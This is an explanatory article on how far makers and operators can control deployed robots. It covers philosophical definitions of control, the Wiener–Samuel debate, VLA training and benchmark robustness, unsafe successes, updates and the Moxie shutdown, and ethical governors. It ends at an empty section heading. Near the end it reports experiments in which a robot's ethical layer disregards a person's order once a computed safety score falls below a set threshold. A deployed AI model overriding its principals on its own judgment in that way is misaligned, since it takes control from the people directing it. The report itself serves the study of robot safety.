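# How Far Makers and Operators Can Control a Deployed Robot

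## What it means to control a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with motors. Controlling one, in the broad sense, covers everything people do to determine how it behaves, including programming or training it, giving it commands, limiting its movements, stopping it and examining the information it holds. In a factory, much of this work happens before the robot moves. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the production line as a place that engineers arrange to prevent surprises, with human supervisors who step in on the rare occasion that one occurs. Robots that work among people, by contrast, meet combinations of objects, people and requests that nobody listed beforehand, and their makers increasingly train their behaviour from data instead of writing it out as rules. How far makers and operators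 can still determine what such a robot does, and know what it contains, depends partly on engineering and partly on what "control" means.

### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a parent tells a home robot to clear the kitchen table while a small child is in the room. The table has plates, a half-full mug of tea, a bread knife and a toy the child has not finished with on it. The parent does not mention the child or any of these objects in the instruction.

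The robot has two arms on a wheeled base, with cameras, a microphone and sensors that measure the angle of each joint and the force at each wrist. A reasoning model, a large neural network, turns the request into steps: take the plates to the sink, then the mug, then the knife. Google released a model for this job in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain that talks with people, plans tasks with several steps and hands the movement itself to a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Given "Put the mug in the sink" and the current picture of the table, it produces a stream of short arm and gripper movements. The two models together make up most of the robot's policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it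 does next.

Low-level controllers run below the VLA. These small, fast programs compare each joint's position with its target and correct the motor. The robot's memory holds a map of the flat, standing instructions and logs of earlier jobs. The robot also receives updates, remote commands and perhaps the reasoning model's output over a network link.

These parts run at very different speeds. For a small drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 2 updates a second for the three-dimensional map, 10 for the planner that chooses a path, 30 for object detection and 200 for the controller that keeps the drone on its path. A kitchen robot's rates would differ from these, but they would also vary widely from part to part. The textbook therefore recommends picturing a robot as a network of components that pass information to one another, rather than as a single loop of seeing, thinking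 and acting.

This makes supervision awkward. Every movement passes through the motors as a list of forces and angles, from which nobody could tell whether the robot is handling a mug or a toy. People can read the plan, but it doesn't contain the movement. The planning layer also tracks the work only loosely. In tests that Hansen and Xu report, Google's model placed video frames in the correct one of five bands of task progress 57.4% of the time. When it had to find the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, long enough for a controller running at the drone's rate to make about 190 corrections.

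### Who can reach what

"The maker" of such a robot is often several firms. In one of Google's demonstrations the reasoning model directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and outside developers decide which movement controls the model may call on. A person steering the robot remotely can even take the VLA's place, an arrangement that Google also tested. In the kitchen the parties might look like this:

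| Party | In the kitchen | What the party can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The firm that trained the reasoning model and the VLA | Training data and weights; the running model, if the firm hosts it |
| Robot maker | The firm that built the body and assembled the software | Motors, sensors, low-level controllers, limits on speed and force, updates |
| Operator | A service company that runs the robot from a distance; also the parent, when giving commands on the spot | Commands and settings; for the company, also logs, camera feed and remote takeover |
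| User | The parent, as the person the robot serves | Spoken requests and the off switch |
| Bystander | The child | Nothing except through the robot's sensors |

Nobody in the table can control every part of the robot. A robot maker that licenses a VLA from another firm can lower the arm's top speed, but it may be unable to retrain the network that decides where the arm goes. The child, who is the most likely to get hurt, can't command the robot at all. The child still influences the robot a good deal, since moving the toy changes what the arm does next, but most people would hesitate to call that control.

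### Driving a thing into the state one wants

In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019), Winning lists more than a dozen theories in philosophy, psychology and biology that rely on the notion of control, but finds very few attempts to analyse it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives one of the clearest in *Elbow Room* (1984), where he says that A controls B if A can drive B into any of B's normal states that A wants B to be in.

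That definition concerns what A *can* do, so a parent who watches without interfering may still be in control. It covers only B's normal states, so a parent who cannot make the robot climb the wall has no less control. It also requires A to want something, so the child, who diverts the arm by accident, does not control it.

Under this definition, A can control B without controlling every force that acts on B. In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter that draws on Dennett, Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who cannot control the wind but keeps a free kick well under control by allowing for it, and so scores. Likewise, an operator can control a robot without deciding where the child walks, as long as the robot ends up in the state the operator wants wherever the child goes.

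In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to distinguish causing something from controlling it. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but cannot control it after the release, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aeroplane keeps control until it lands. A maker that ships a robot with fixed weights and no network link is in the thrower's position. An update channel and remote commands give the maker some of the pilot's control.

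How much has to be controlled depends on the robot's body. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett borrowed the engineers' term "degrees of freedom", the independent ways in which a thing can move, and noted that each one in a robot's arm has to be controlled. Two arms with seven joints each have fourteen, not counting the grippers and wheels. A parent who tells the robot to "clear the table" specifies only the outcome, and the robot's policy determines how each part moves.

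For some purposes, controlling the outcome is enough. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. They drop the idea of control *over* a thing because a government or a schoolteacher can be in control without the physical levers that engineering definitions assume. By this standard, the parent is in control if the table reliably ends up clear and everyone unhurt, whether or not the parent could have steered the arm. Their reason for dropping the engineering definitions is weaker for a robot, which is an engineered system. An outcome that is reliable on most days also doesn't help when the child reaches for the knife, because someone or something must then be able to put the arm into a particular state. But Chin and colleagues also insist that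 control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which applies equally to robots. The parent may control which job gets done while the robot maker controls how fast the arm may swing.

### Acting on a robot and knowing its state

Control engineers distinguish two properties. A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. It is *observable* if engineers can work out its internal state from a finite record of its inputs and outputs. A system can have either property without the other. If a gripper's motor fails but its position sensor still works, the operator can see where the fingers are but cannot move them. An operator whose gripper has a working motor but no force or slip sensor can close the fingers without being able to tell whether they hold a mug. For linear systems, in which the next state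 is a weighted sum of the present state and the input, engineers can check both properties with a short matrix calculation. They have no comparably simple check for a large neural network processing images of a cluttered table.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrated the second property with a medical example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. Wiener argued that the power to change a machine's course is useless to people who lack the information to decide when to use it.

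The paper *Physical limits of inference* (2007) formally defines the same distinction. A device "semi-controls" a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, some setting of the device forces that value. To "control" the quantity, the device must also correctly infer the value it has forced. A remote operator whose stop command works but whose video feed is blank has at most semi-control.

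Knowing where the arm is, however, falls far short of knowing what the robot contains. Its contents are all the information it holds: code, learned weights, instructions, maps, memories and logs. The off switch works for a parent who has no idea what is in the memory, and an auditor with a complete copy of the memory cannot halt the arm. "Full control" is therefore a bundle of at least five abilities:

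- **Setting:** fixing in advance how the robot will behave, for instance that it never carries a knife past a child.
- **Predicting:** knowing before the job starts what it will do with the toy.
- **Directing:** changing its course during the job, as when the parent says "leave the mug".
- **Stopping:** bringing it to a harmless halt at any moment.
- **Inspecting:** finding out what it holds, such as recordings of the child or an instruction that someone slipped in.

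Strength in one of these abilities says little about the others.

### Wiener and Samuel

The best-known quarrel over whether people control the machines they build was about two of these abilities, though neither side described it that way. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a May 1960 article in *Science*, he attacked the assumption, which he ascribed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People took this assumption to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy.

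Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game programs score each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then play the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and shifts the weights towards those that fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the program played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. He wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

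The other half of the argument concerned time. A driver who sees a wall may brake too late to avoid hitting it. Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but they cannot avert anything if they understand it only after the machine has finished its task. Anyone who starts a fast and irrevocable process therefore needs to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really have.

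Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History quotes him as saying that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

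Samuel and Wiener agreed on the facts of the game. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* had reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. It started from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose proper weights nobody knew. Everything the program later did followed from that starting point and the games it played, so Samuel was right that its behaviour came from what was put into it. But he could not have written down the final weights beforehand, and if he could have, there would have been little reason to make the program learn. Determining a program means fixing what it will compute from any given input, which is different from knowing the results before it runs, and often nobody can get those results except by running it. Some questions about programs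 are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Samuel's claim about where behaviour comes from is therefore compatible with Wiener's claim about what makers can anticipate. It also doesn't refute the argument from speed, which applies even to machines without a will, such as cars.

The phrase "put in" applies more loosely to a VLA than it did to a checkers program. The VLA's maker supplies a training procedure and many recordings, which no one person may have watched in full, and the rest of the input comes from the kitchen through the cameras. Suppose that in many of those recordings people clear a table by sweeping whatever is left into a bin, and the robot sweeps the toy into the bin too. Samuel could trace the act back to the training, which matters for responsibility, but the act would still have surprised everyone in the room.

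Samuel never changed his mind, and in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his later writings almost paranoid. He endorsed the younger Wiener's view that machines have no purpose of their own and are dangerous only as embodiments of human "stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel concedes a good deal here, because Wiener feared that people would notice too late a shortcoming in what they had put into the machine.

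### Autonomy as self-control

Both men wrote about machines that run without anyone at the controls, and roboticists usually mean little more than that by "autonomy". *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers that used the word or a related one. Only 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those definitions included the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Three papers concerned what Kim and colleagues call intentional autonomy, the robot's own goal-directed part in the work. They argue that this varies separately from how closely an operator is involved. A remotely steered robot and a swarm of drones under human command both have a closely involved operator, but the steered robot would sit idle without one, while the drones do much of the work themselves.

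Philosophers tend to start with a thing's control of itself. Dennett (2018) writes in *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness* that "autonomy is self-control" and ascribes a simple form of it to bacteria and oak trees. Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree and takes three scales from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far a thing's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise from within instead of from an outside design, and how far the thing can examine and change them. If a robot loses its connection and its arm keeps swinging, no operator is controlling it, and it is not controlling itself either.

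One formal objection is that no device can control itself in the strict sense used in *Physical limits of inference*. That sense requires a device to be right about what it forces, including its own conclusions. Dennett's everyday sense of control is looser. Self-control inside a robot also usually means that one part governs another, as when a low-level controller holds a joint steady.

A robot can control itself in this looser sense without reducing other people's control over it. A robot that reliably brings itself to the state its policy aims at is easier to direct, because an instruction such as "leave the mug" then works. Wheeler, following Dennett, notes that people can sometimes control a self-controlling thing through its surroundings without undermining its autonomy. A parent who moves the knife to a high shelf does something similar. The harder cases are robots far along Boden's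 scales, whose own history has altered the policy that their makers tested. The operator's absence is a poor guide to any of this, because when the parent leaves the kitchen, the robot becomes more autonomous by roboticists' usual measure even though its policy hasn't changed.

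## Setting behaviour through training and updates

The firm that trains a robot's model has the best chance of setting the robot's behaviour in advance, but only indirectly. In older artificial intelligence, designers wrote a description of the relevant part of the world and adjusted it when a result was wrong. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, contrasts this with machine learning, where the designer picks only a family of models and an algorithm builds the model from data. The designer loses control over the details and makes later corrections mostly by trial and error.

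The maker of a vision-language-action model (VLA) chooses the data, the objective (the number that training pushes up or down) and the tests. An algorithm then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody picks individually.

### Four stages of training

Many VLAs begin as a network already trained on images and text. One example is π0.7, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines Google's open Gemma 3 model, which has four billion weights, with a smaller network of 860 million weights that generates the movements. Physical Intelligence chose which model to start from, but Google chose the training data that set the starting values of more than four-fifths of the weights. Much of what the finished robot associates with the word "knife" probably comes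 from that data.

In the next stage, people steer robots through tasks while the maker records the camera images and movements. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's movements resemble the recorded ones. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes training on recordings of thousands of tasks on three robots, one of them a humanoid. Physical Intelligence also trains on videos of people and on runs by its own earlier policies, including clumsy ones. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) explains that labels for speed and quality make the clumsy runs usable, because the operator can later ask for a fast, good performance. The maker decides what to record and how to label it, but not which regularities the network learns. For example, if every demonstrator happened to clear the table from the left, the robot may do so too.

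Fine-tuning then fits the network to a particular body and set of tasks, using a smaller set of examples from that robot. The maker chooses these examples, and gaps in them can make the robot fail. In the real-robot tests in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a policy without extra robot pre-training often froze when a cube started in a position the training examples covered poorly.

Some makers add reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Physical Intelligence used this method to improve the speed and robustness of policies for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, then trained π0.7 on the resulting experience. The maker chooses how to score the task, and the algorithm finds movements that score well. If the score counts only plates cleared per minute, it doesn't limit how close the arm passes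 to a nearby child.

Training can give a robot skills that its makers did not expect. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer, yet its π0.7 model made a fair attempt at loading a sweet potato into one, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After a lot of searching through its training data, the company found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some material from a public dataset, none of which looked much like what the robot now did. π0.7 also folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but were using those arms for the first time. These skills were welcome, but a maker that has to search its own data to explain a skill can't list all the skills it has shipped.

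### Why a low training error does not settle behaviour

The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the maker has *n* demonstrations of *H* steps each. At step *t* of demonstration *i* the robot is in state $x_{i,t}$ and the demonstrator makes the movement $u_{i,t}$. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the policy $\pi_\theta$ answer as the demonstrator did:

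$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(x_{i,t}) - u_{i,t}\right\rVert^2$$

Training for current VLAs often uses a measure of mismatch other than squared distance, but it too averages over recorded states, all of which resulted from the demonstrators' movements. When the robot works alone, its own movements produce the next state. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left, the mug tips slightly, and the cameras capture an image that no demonstrator produced. The formula does not constrain the robot's response to that image, so the next movement may be worse and lead to an even less familiar image.

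*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for how quickly errors add up. It assumes that the policy errs with probability ε at each step and that every step from the first error onward is lost. The first error falls on step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils *H* − *t* + 1 steps of an *H*-step task, so the expected loss is at most ε*H*². A policy that errs at one step in a thousand loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task, but about 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. The paper also proves that no learning algorithm can improve on the *H*² growth without further assumptions.

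Robots face a harder version of this problem, because their movements vary continuously and a learned policy is almost always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They proved that in some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrators' data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

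Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with a demonstrator whose corrections stabilise that world but would destabilise the other. The robot can't tell from the recordings which world it is in, so a policy that imitates the demonstrator risks amplifying its own mistakes. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not be imitating anyone. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually outperformed every learned policy.

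The researchers built this worst case on purpose, and it doesn't predict how a kitchen arm will do. In the same work, they found that the damage shrinks if the policy commits to several movements at a time ("action chunking"), if it draws its movements from a richer probability distribution, or if the demonstrations spread widely enough to include states off the usual path. Makers can also let the robot run and ask the demonstrator for corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two of these remedies. Makers can therefore often improve the robot's behaviour most by changing the data, recording people who recover from a tipped mug as well as people who never tip one.

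### Moved cameras, dim lights and reworded requests

Only testing can show how well a particular policy works outside the conditions covered by its training data. Many policies succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten openly available policies on versions of these tasks with one kind of change at a time, such as a moved camera, a different starting pose for the arm, new lighting or a reworded instruction. Success rates often fell sharply. The rate for π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a new starting pose.

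Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm, and the researchers' follow-up tests showed why. One leading policy did about as well on a group of object-handling tasks without any instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A robot that ignores instructions in this way would take the mug to the sink even after the parent had said to leave it.

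Later policies do much better on the full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The table compares the original study's results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT with those in *RoboSeed* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026).

| Policy | Source | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
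| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| E0.5 | *E0.5* | 84.4% | 83.7% | 98.5% | 88.8% |

VLAs now appear less brittle than the 2025 figures suggested, but their weak spots differ from one policy to the next. ΔWAM nearly equals E0.5 overall but succeeds only 58.4% of the time when the layout of objects changes, which a child with a toy can cause. Training can repair a weakness if the data covers it. Fei and colleagues retrained one policy on more than 20,000 varied runs, and its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

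Policies still do much worse in cluttered scenes they haven't been specifically trained for. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in simulated rooms with crowded surfaces, hidden objects and tools that have a right and a wrong end. No policy had a success rate above 30% on any task. Success rates fell by more than half when five or more other objects were near the target, compared with a clear surface, mostly because the arm reached for the wrong object. When the request called for gripping a particular part, such as the handle of a hot pan, the robot gripped the correct part only about half the time. The five policies have different designs but failed in similar ways, and the researchers suspect this is because all five were fine-tuned on shared data. If they are right, operators may not get better results by buying from a different maker.

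Real robots are also sensitive to what their training covered. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 88.9% success on three tasks when the cameras were where they had been in training, and 53.3% when they were elsewhere. A new training method raised success with the cameras elsewhere to 74.4%. In *WLA³* (2026), a robot reached 81.9% success on six tasks when object positions, lighting and background were changed, 15.7 points above a strong earlier model.

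Google's own figures show the same pattern. It scores its robots on progress through a task, so partial completion earns credit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists scores of 0.83 in familiar conditions and 0.81 when only the look of the scene changes, but 0.54 when the robot has to adapt its movements. All of these results predate the model introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which Parada (2026) describes as Google's most capable VLA. The newest systems may well score higher.

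A stable average success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on four simulated kitchen chores in pairs of runs. The second run in each pair used the same starting scene and random numbers but changed one factor. Turning a camera by up to two degrees left the success rate unchanged, but 8 of the 80 pairs changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success. Dimming the lights barely changed the average, but between 12 and 18 outcomes changed. The study covers only one policy because two others performed the chores too poorly for the test to be useful. A maker can therefore quote an accurate, stable success rate and still be unable to tell a parent whether the robot will complete a particular chore that evening.

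### Successes that break a safety limit

A robot can also complete a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 VLA policies on LIBERO and a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Three were tested on both, making 27 policy–benchmark entries. The study kept the tasks and the definition of success the same but added a second score for each run, which checks up to eight kinds of limit. A run is unsafe if, for example, a contact exceeds 200 newtons, an object that the robot should have left alone moves more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. Limits apply only where they make sense, so a bottle going into a wine rack is allowed to tilt.

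On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but these 15 broke a limit in 18–28% of all their runs. In the kitchens, each policy broke a limit in 38–56% of its successful runs. Better performance didn't prevent this. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate, 81.9%, but in 37.7% of all its runs it succeeded and also broke a limit, and it ranked sixth of nine on safety.

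Fan and colleagues suggest that the training objectives explain this. The policies learned to match movements or reach an end state, and the maker set no objective for force, tilt or nearby objects such as a salt shaker, so the robot's handling of them was left to chance.

The percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits, and a 5-millimetre nudge is a strict limit for a kitchen. Simulated contact forces also depend partly on the software. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule rather than with any one robot. However, a small trial on a real arm also found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes. The simulated scenes contain no people, so even a perfect score would give the parent no evidence about the child's safety.

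The same study shows that a maker can control more of a robot's behaviour by measuring more of it. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by the policy π0.5. Both runs in a pair began from the same starting position, but only one was safe, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer that one. Success labels alone could not have produced this preference, because both runs had succeeded. On new starting positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

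### After the sale

Once the robot is in the kitchen, the maker's hold over it depends mostly on where the model runs and who can change it.

| Arrangement | What the maker can still do | What passes to others |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the maker's servers | Change, restrict or end it for every robot at once | The wording of requests and what goes into memory |
| Model runs on the robot, which takes updates | Replace weights and settings when the robot connects | Behaviour between updates |
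| Model runs on the robot with no network | Nothing from a distance | Everything that physical access allows |
| Weights are public | Publish a newer version | Copying, retraining and use |

Behaviour can change in any of these arrangements without a change in the weights. The robot's memory is part of the model's input, so a standing instruction from last month can alter what the robot does with the mug today. Coaching can also lead to changes in the weights. After people had talked π0.7 through the air fryer task several times, Physical Intelligence used their instructions to fine-tune the planning part, which then produced the steps by itself. A parent who coaches a robot in this way supplies training data. If the data goes back to the maker, the maker learns what happens in real kitchens and can retrain on it, which increases the maker's control. If the robot instead retrained itself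 at home, it would be running a policy that the maker had not tested.

An over-the-air update, which the robot downloads from the maker, can replace the weights, the low-level controllers or the robot constitution (written rules among the model's instructions). In one night, the maker can correct the habit of sweeping toys into the bin for the robots in every home. It could not correct older appliances this way. But the new weights come from the same process as the old ones and can perform worse. In Fan and colleagues' LIBERO results, GR00T-N1.7 scored below GR00T-N1.6 on success (94.2% against 97.1%) and safety (72.0% against 78.4%). The two versions were fine-tuned separately for the test, so the newer base model may not be the cause. As with the two-degree camera turn, an update may also make a chore that used to work fail in some homes while the maker's average stays flat.

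Makers have the most control when they host the model that runs the robot. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test service through which customers upload their own data, fine-tune its models and run them on its cloud. The customer decides what the robot should learn, but the firm can still withdraw or replace the model. In effect, this lets the firm disable the robot remotely, even without a purpose-built off switch.

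In July 2026, Google also gave selected testers access to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a VLA that runs on the robot itself without a network. According to Google DeepMind's product page, it adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports that as the hours of data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another.

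This means the robot maker, or a skilled customer, helps shape the policy. Google can choose its testers and advise them. The card recommends adding a reasoning model for safety judgements, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and safety mechanisms in the hardware, but Google can't check remotely whether anyone has followed this advice. According to the card, Google evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and moving platforms are outside its scope. The kitchen robot has wheels, so a firm that used this model in it would be relying on tests of a different kind of machine.

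Publishing a model's weights further reduces the maker's control, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Public weights let Fan and colleagues, who work at two universities, test firms' policies and make one of them safer without the maker's help. But a user who wanted a faster, rougher robot could train one by the same method with the labels swapped. The maker might learn of it only after an accident, if at all.

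### When the maker closes

A robot that relies on hosted software can stop working if the company hosting it closes. Embodied, a US company, sold Moxie, a talking companion robot for children. In December 2024, Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) that Embodied was shutting down and expected all Moxies to stop working, probably within days. Embodied blamed the last-minute collapse of a funding round. In its *Closing FAQs*, it told parents that Moxie could not work without cloud services, that repairs would end and that the company could not offer refunds. It added that its terms of service had always allowed it to end the services at any time without notice.

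Moxie's safeguards ran on the same servers. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes KidFilter, the cloud software that kept the robot's conversations to topics suitable for children. Toy robots made by Anki had earlier been in the same position. When Anki closed, Ackerman had to ask the company what would happen to the servers that kept its robots working (*Consumer Robotics Company Anki Abruptly Shuts Down*).

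Embodied then used its last update to hand control of the robot to its owners. The letter *OpenMoxie Release* announced software that owners could run at home in place of the company's cloud, provided they installed the final over-the-air version before the servers stopped, by 30 January at the latest. The company offered no support or security patches and did not promise that any of it would work. A robot that missed the update stopped working, and the company could no longer correct what an updated robot said to a child.

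## Ethical rules built into the robot

Training cannot cover every possible arrangement of a child, a toy and a knife, so the maker can also give the robot an internal ethical code, a set of rules or values that the robot applies when choosing between actions. The maker decides only what matters, for instance that a cut hand is much worse than an uncleared table, and the robot works out what to do in each situation.

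Ethical rules built into a robot can extend the maker's control or replace it, depending on how much the robot has to work out for itself. "Never move the arm faster than 20 centimetres a second" leaves it almost nothing to work out, while "Never let a child come to harm" requires it to decide what counts as harm, how likely it is and what an arm could do to prevent it.

### Asimov's laws and the ethical governor

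The most famous ethical code for robots is the set of three ranked laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". First, a robot must not harm people or stand by while they come to harm. Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First Law. Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

The story is about these laws failing. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells how people on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch fuel they badly need from a pool, where it senses danger. Speedy ends up circling the pool, drawn in by the order and driven back by self-protection. A strict ranking of the laws would have sent it straight to the fuel, but here they work more like forces of varying strength, which balance at a certain distance from the pool. A man breaks the deadlock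 by putting himself in danger, so that the First Law outweighs everything else.

For decades engineers could do little with Asimov's laws of robotics. Sermanet and colleagues quote the reason roboticists gave in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who worked on military robots, proposed an ethical governor, which is easier to build. It is a separate component that checks each plan against a list of prohibitions before the robot carries it out, and blocks any plan that breaks one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) point out in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that a separate component can act as a last check before the robot moves, and that engineers can examine it without taking the rest of the controller apart.

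A governor that only blocks plans cannot make the robot act. If a child is reaching for a knife and the governor rejects every movement near a child, the robot stands still while the child keeps reaching. Asimov's First Law covers this case because it forbids harm through inaction. To follow that law, a robot has to compare what happens if it acts with what happens if it doesn't.

### Simulating an action before taking it

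Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that makes this comparison, together with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, calls the added component a consequence engine. It runs through four steps, over and over:

1. It lists the actions open to the robot, such as standing still, turning left, going straight ahead or turning right.
2. It simulates each action, using a model of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby.
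3. It scores how badly each simulated action turns out for the robot and for each person.
4. It chooses. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action with the least bad outcome for the people.

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives sample scores of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in, so a collision counts as less harmful than a fall.

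| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |

The person's scores differ between the robot's possible actions, so the robot turns right and accepts a collision to keep the person from falling into a hole. It does this without a rule written specifically for that situation. If the person were walking somewhere harmless, the robot would stand still or turn left.

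The team tested the engine on small wheeled robots, using a marked patch of floor to represent a hole. They told one robot where the hole was. A second robot, standing in for a person, could not sense the hole and drove straight at it. Every time, the first robot left its own route, came close enough to trigger the second robot's collision avoidance, and so turned it away.

Then they added a second stand-in, also heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two. In 33 runs it saved both stand-ins 3 times and only one 16 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed the robot dithering, as Winfield calls it, by starting towards one stand-in, then switching almost at once to the other and losing the seconds it needed.

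This resembles Speedy's problem. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had addressed it in a later novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and sticks to its choice. Vanderelst and Winfield used a related method in 2017. Their ethical layer overrode the robot's current course only when the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so small fluctuations didn't cause needless switches. Such a margin would probably have prevented some of the 14 failures, but it doesn't settle which person to save. Winfield thought ethicists should answer that question, not engineers.

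The 2017 experiments also tested what happens when the ethical code conflicts with an order. Vanderelst and Winfield used two humanoid robots, one with the ethical layer and one as a stand-in for a person. When the stand-in told the robot to go to a dangerous spot, the robot went. In another test, the stand-in sent the robot to a safe spot and then walked towards danger itself. The robot broke off, blocked the stand-in's way, and carried out the order afterwards. For each simulated action, the program calculated the stand-in's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and it disregarded obedience if that value was 0.75 or lower.

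This result matters more to the question of control than the successful rescues do, because the ethical layer shifted some control from the person giving orders to whoever had set the threshold. Vanderelst and Winfield arbitrarily chose the numbers that convert distance into safety, and report that other values gave similar behaviour. An arbitrary choice is harmless in a laboratory with one hazard, but in a home the same kind of number would determine when the robot stops obeying the parent.

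### What a proof about the engine covers

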